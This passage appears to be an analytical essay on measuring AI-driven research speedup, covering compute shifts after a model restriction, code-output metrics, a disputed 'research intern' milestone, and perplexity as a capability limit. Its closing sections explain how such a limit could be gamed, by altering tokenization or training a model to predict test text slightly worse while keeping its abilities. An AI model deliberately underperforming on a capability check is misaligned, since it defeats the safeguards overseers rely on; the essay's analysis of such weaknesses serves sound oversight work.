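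Tracking only total computing power can miss restrictions on individual models. In August, OpenAI restricted work on Astra, its most capable model at the time, because of concerns about the model's hacking abilities. The computing power used for Astra-class reinforcement learning fell by 59% in the following week. About 85% of that computing power went to other models, so the total for this kind of work hardly changed, even though the restriction could have considerably affected progress on the best model.

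The same problem arises with code. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that this means a researcher's effective output more than doubled, provided that each line is as good and as concise as before. Under the square-root rule from METR's example of the engineer who writes documents and pull requests, producing eight times as much code and no more of anything else multiplies the value of the output by √8, or about 2.8. But with equal weights and the elasticity that Demirer and colleagues estimated from GitHub, the value would rise by only about 26%. The amount of code merged doesn't show which formula applies to AI research.

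The quieter help channel is better evidence of progress than the spending, because waiting for help used to delay researchers. OpenAI says it knows of no other human-run support channel that took over the questions. But researchers may now just spend longer waiting for something else, such as computing power. OpenAI acknowledges that the tasks that are hardest to automate will become the important bottlenecks, and that overall progress probably won't grow as fast as its metrics.

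In the same post, OpenAI said it had met its September 2026 deadline for the automated "research intern", its name for a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction. Gear Live (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and graded the result. Human interns are also there partly to learn what is worth doing, while OpenAI's staff still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue. The definition would be easier to check if it included a success rate. In November, OpenAI published success rates by task length, which help, though no one outside the company has tested them.

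Naam thinks OpenAI has set the standard for openness, and calls Anthropic's redactions irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress. OpenAI's data are easier to examine. But data about agents' running time can't show whether the models themselves are improving faster, which is the more important question and the one METR tried to answer. An assessor needs both kinds of evidence from the same company. If capabilities start improving faster soon after researchers begin using a new model heavily, and the amount of experiment compute is public, AI becomes a much more convincing explanation for the speedup.

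### Perplexity as a limit

A measure of capability has to be even more robust if companies use it to limit themselves, because they have a reason to keep their measured capability low. If AI companies agreed not to pass a certain level of capability until they had shown that their safeguards were adequate, they could define that level by perplexity.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, at each point, gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities it gave to the N tokens that actually came next,

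perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Suppose a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The product of these probabilities is 1/64, and its cube root is 1/4. The perplexity is the reciprocal of that, 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. A lower perplexity means better prediction.

The measure has advantages over the others because it doesn't need graders, timed professionals or tasks that the next model might pass in full. A company can also calculate it cheaply on newly written text that no model has seen in training.

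But a limit on perplexity alone would leave out much of what makes models capable. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at fixing software without making it any better at predicting the next word of a newspaper article. A company could therefore keep making its model more capable without changing its perplexity, and the limit would give the company a reason to rely more on that kind of training.

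Companies could also game the measure, perhaps by changing how the model divides text into tokens. If a model treats a word as one token and gives it a probability of 1/16, the perplexity for that word is 16. If it splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/4, the perplexity is 4, although the word is equally likely in both cases. Calculating the measure per character would fix this, but a company could still train a model to predict the test text slightly worse while leaving its other abilities intact.

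These objections are strong if the only limit is on perplexity, but weaker if that limit is used alongside tests of what models can do. If nostalgebraist is right that reinforcement learning explains Anthropic's faster progress, a limit on perplexity alone might have missed much of the acceleration that METR measured.
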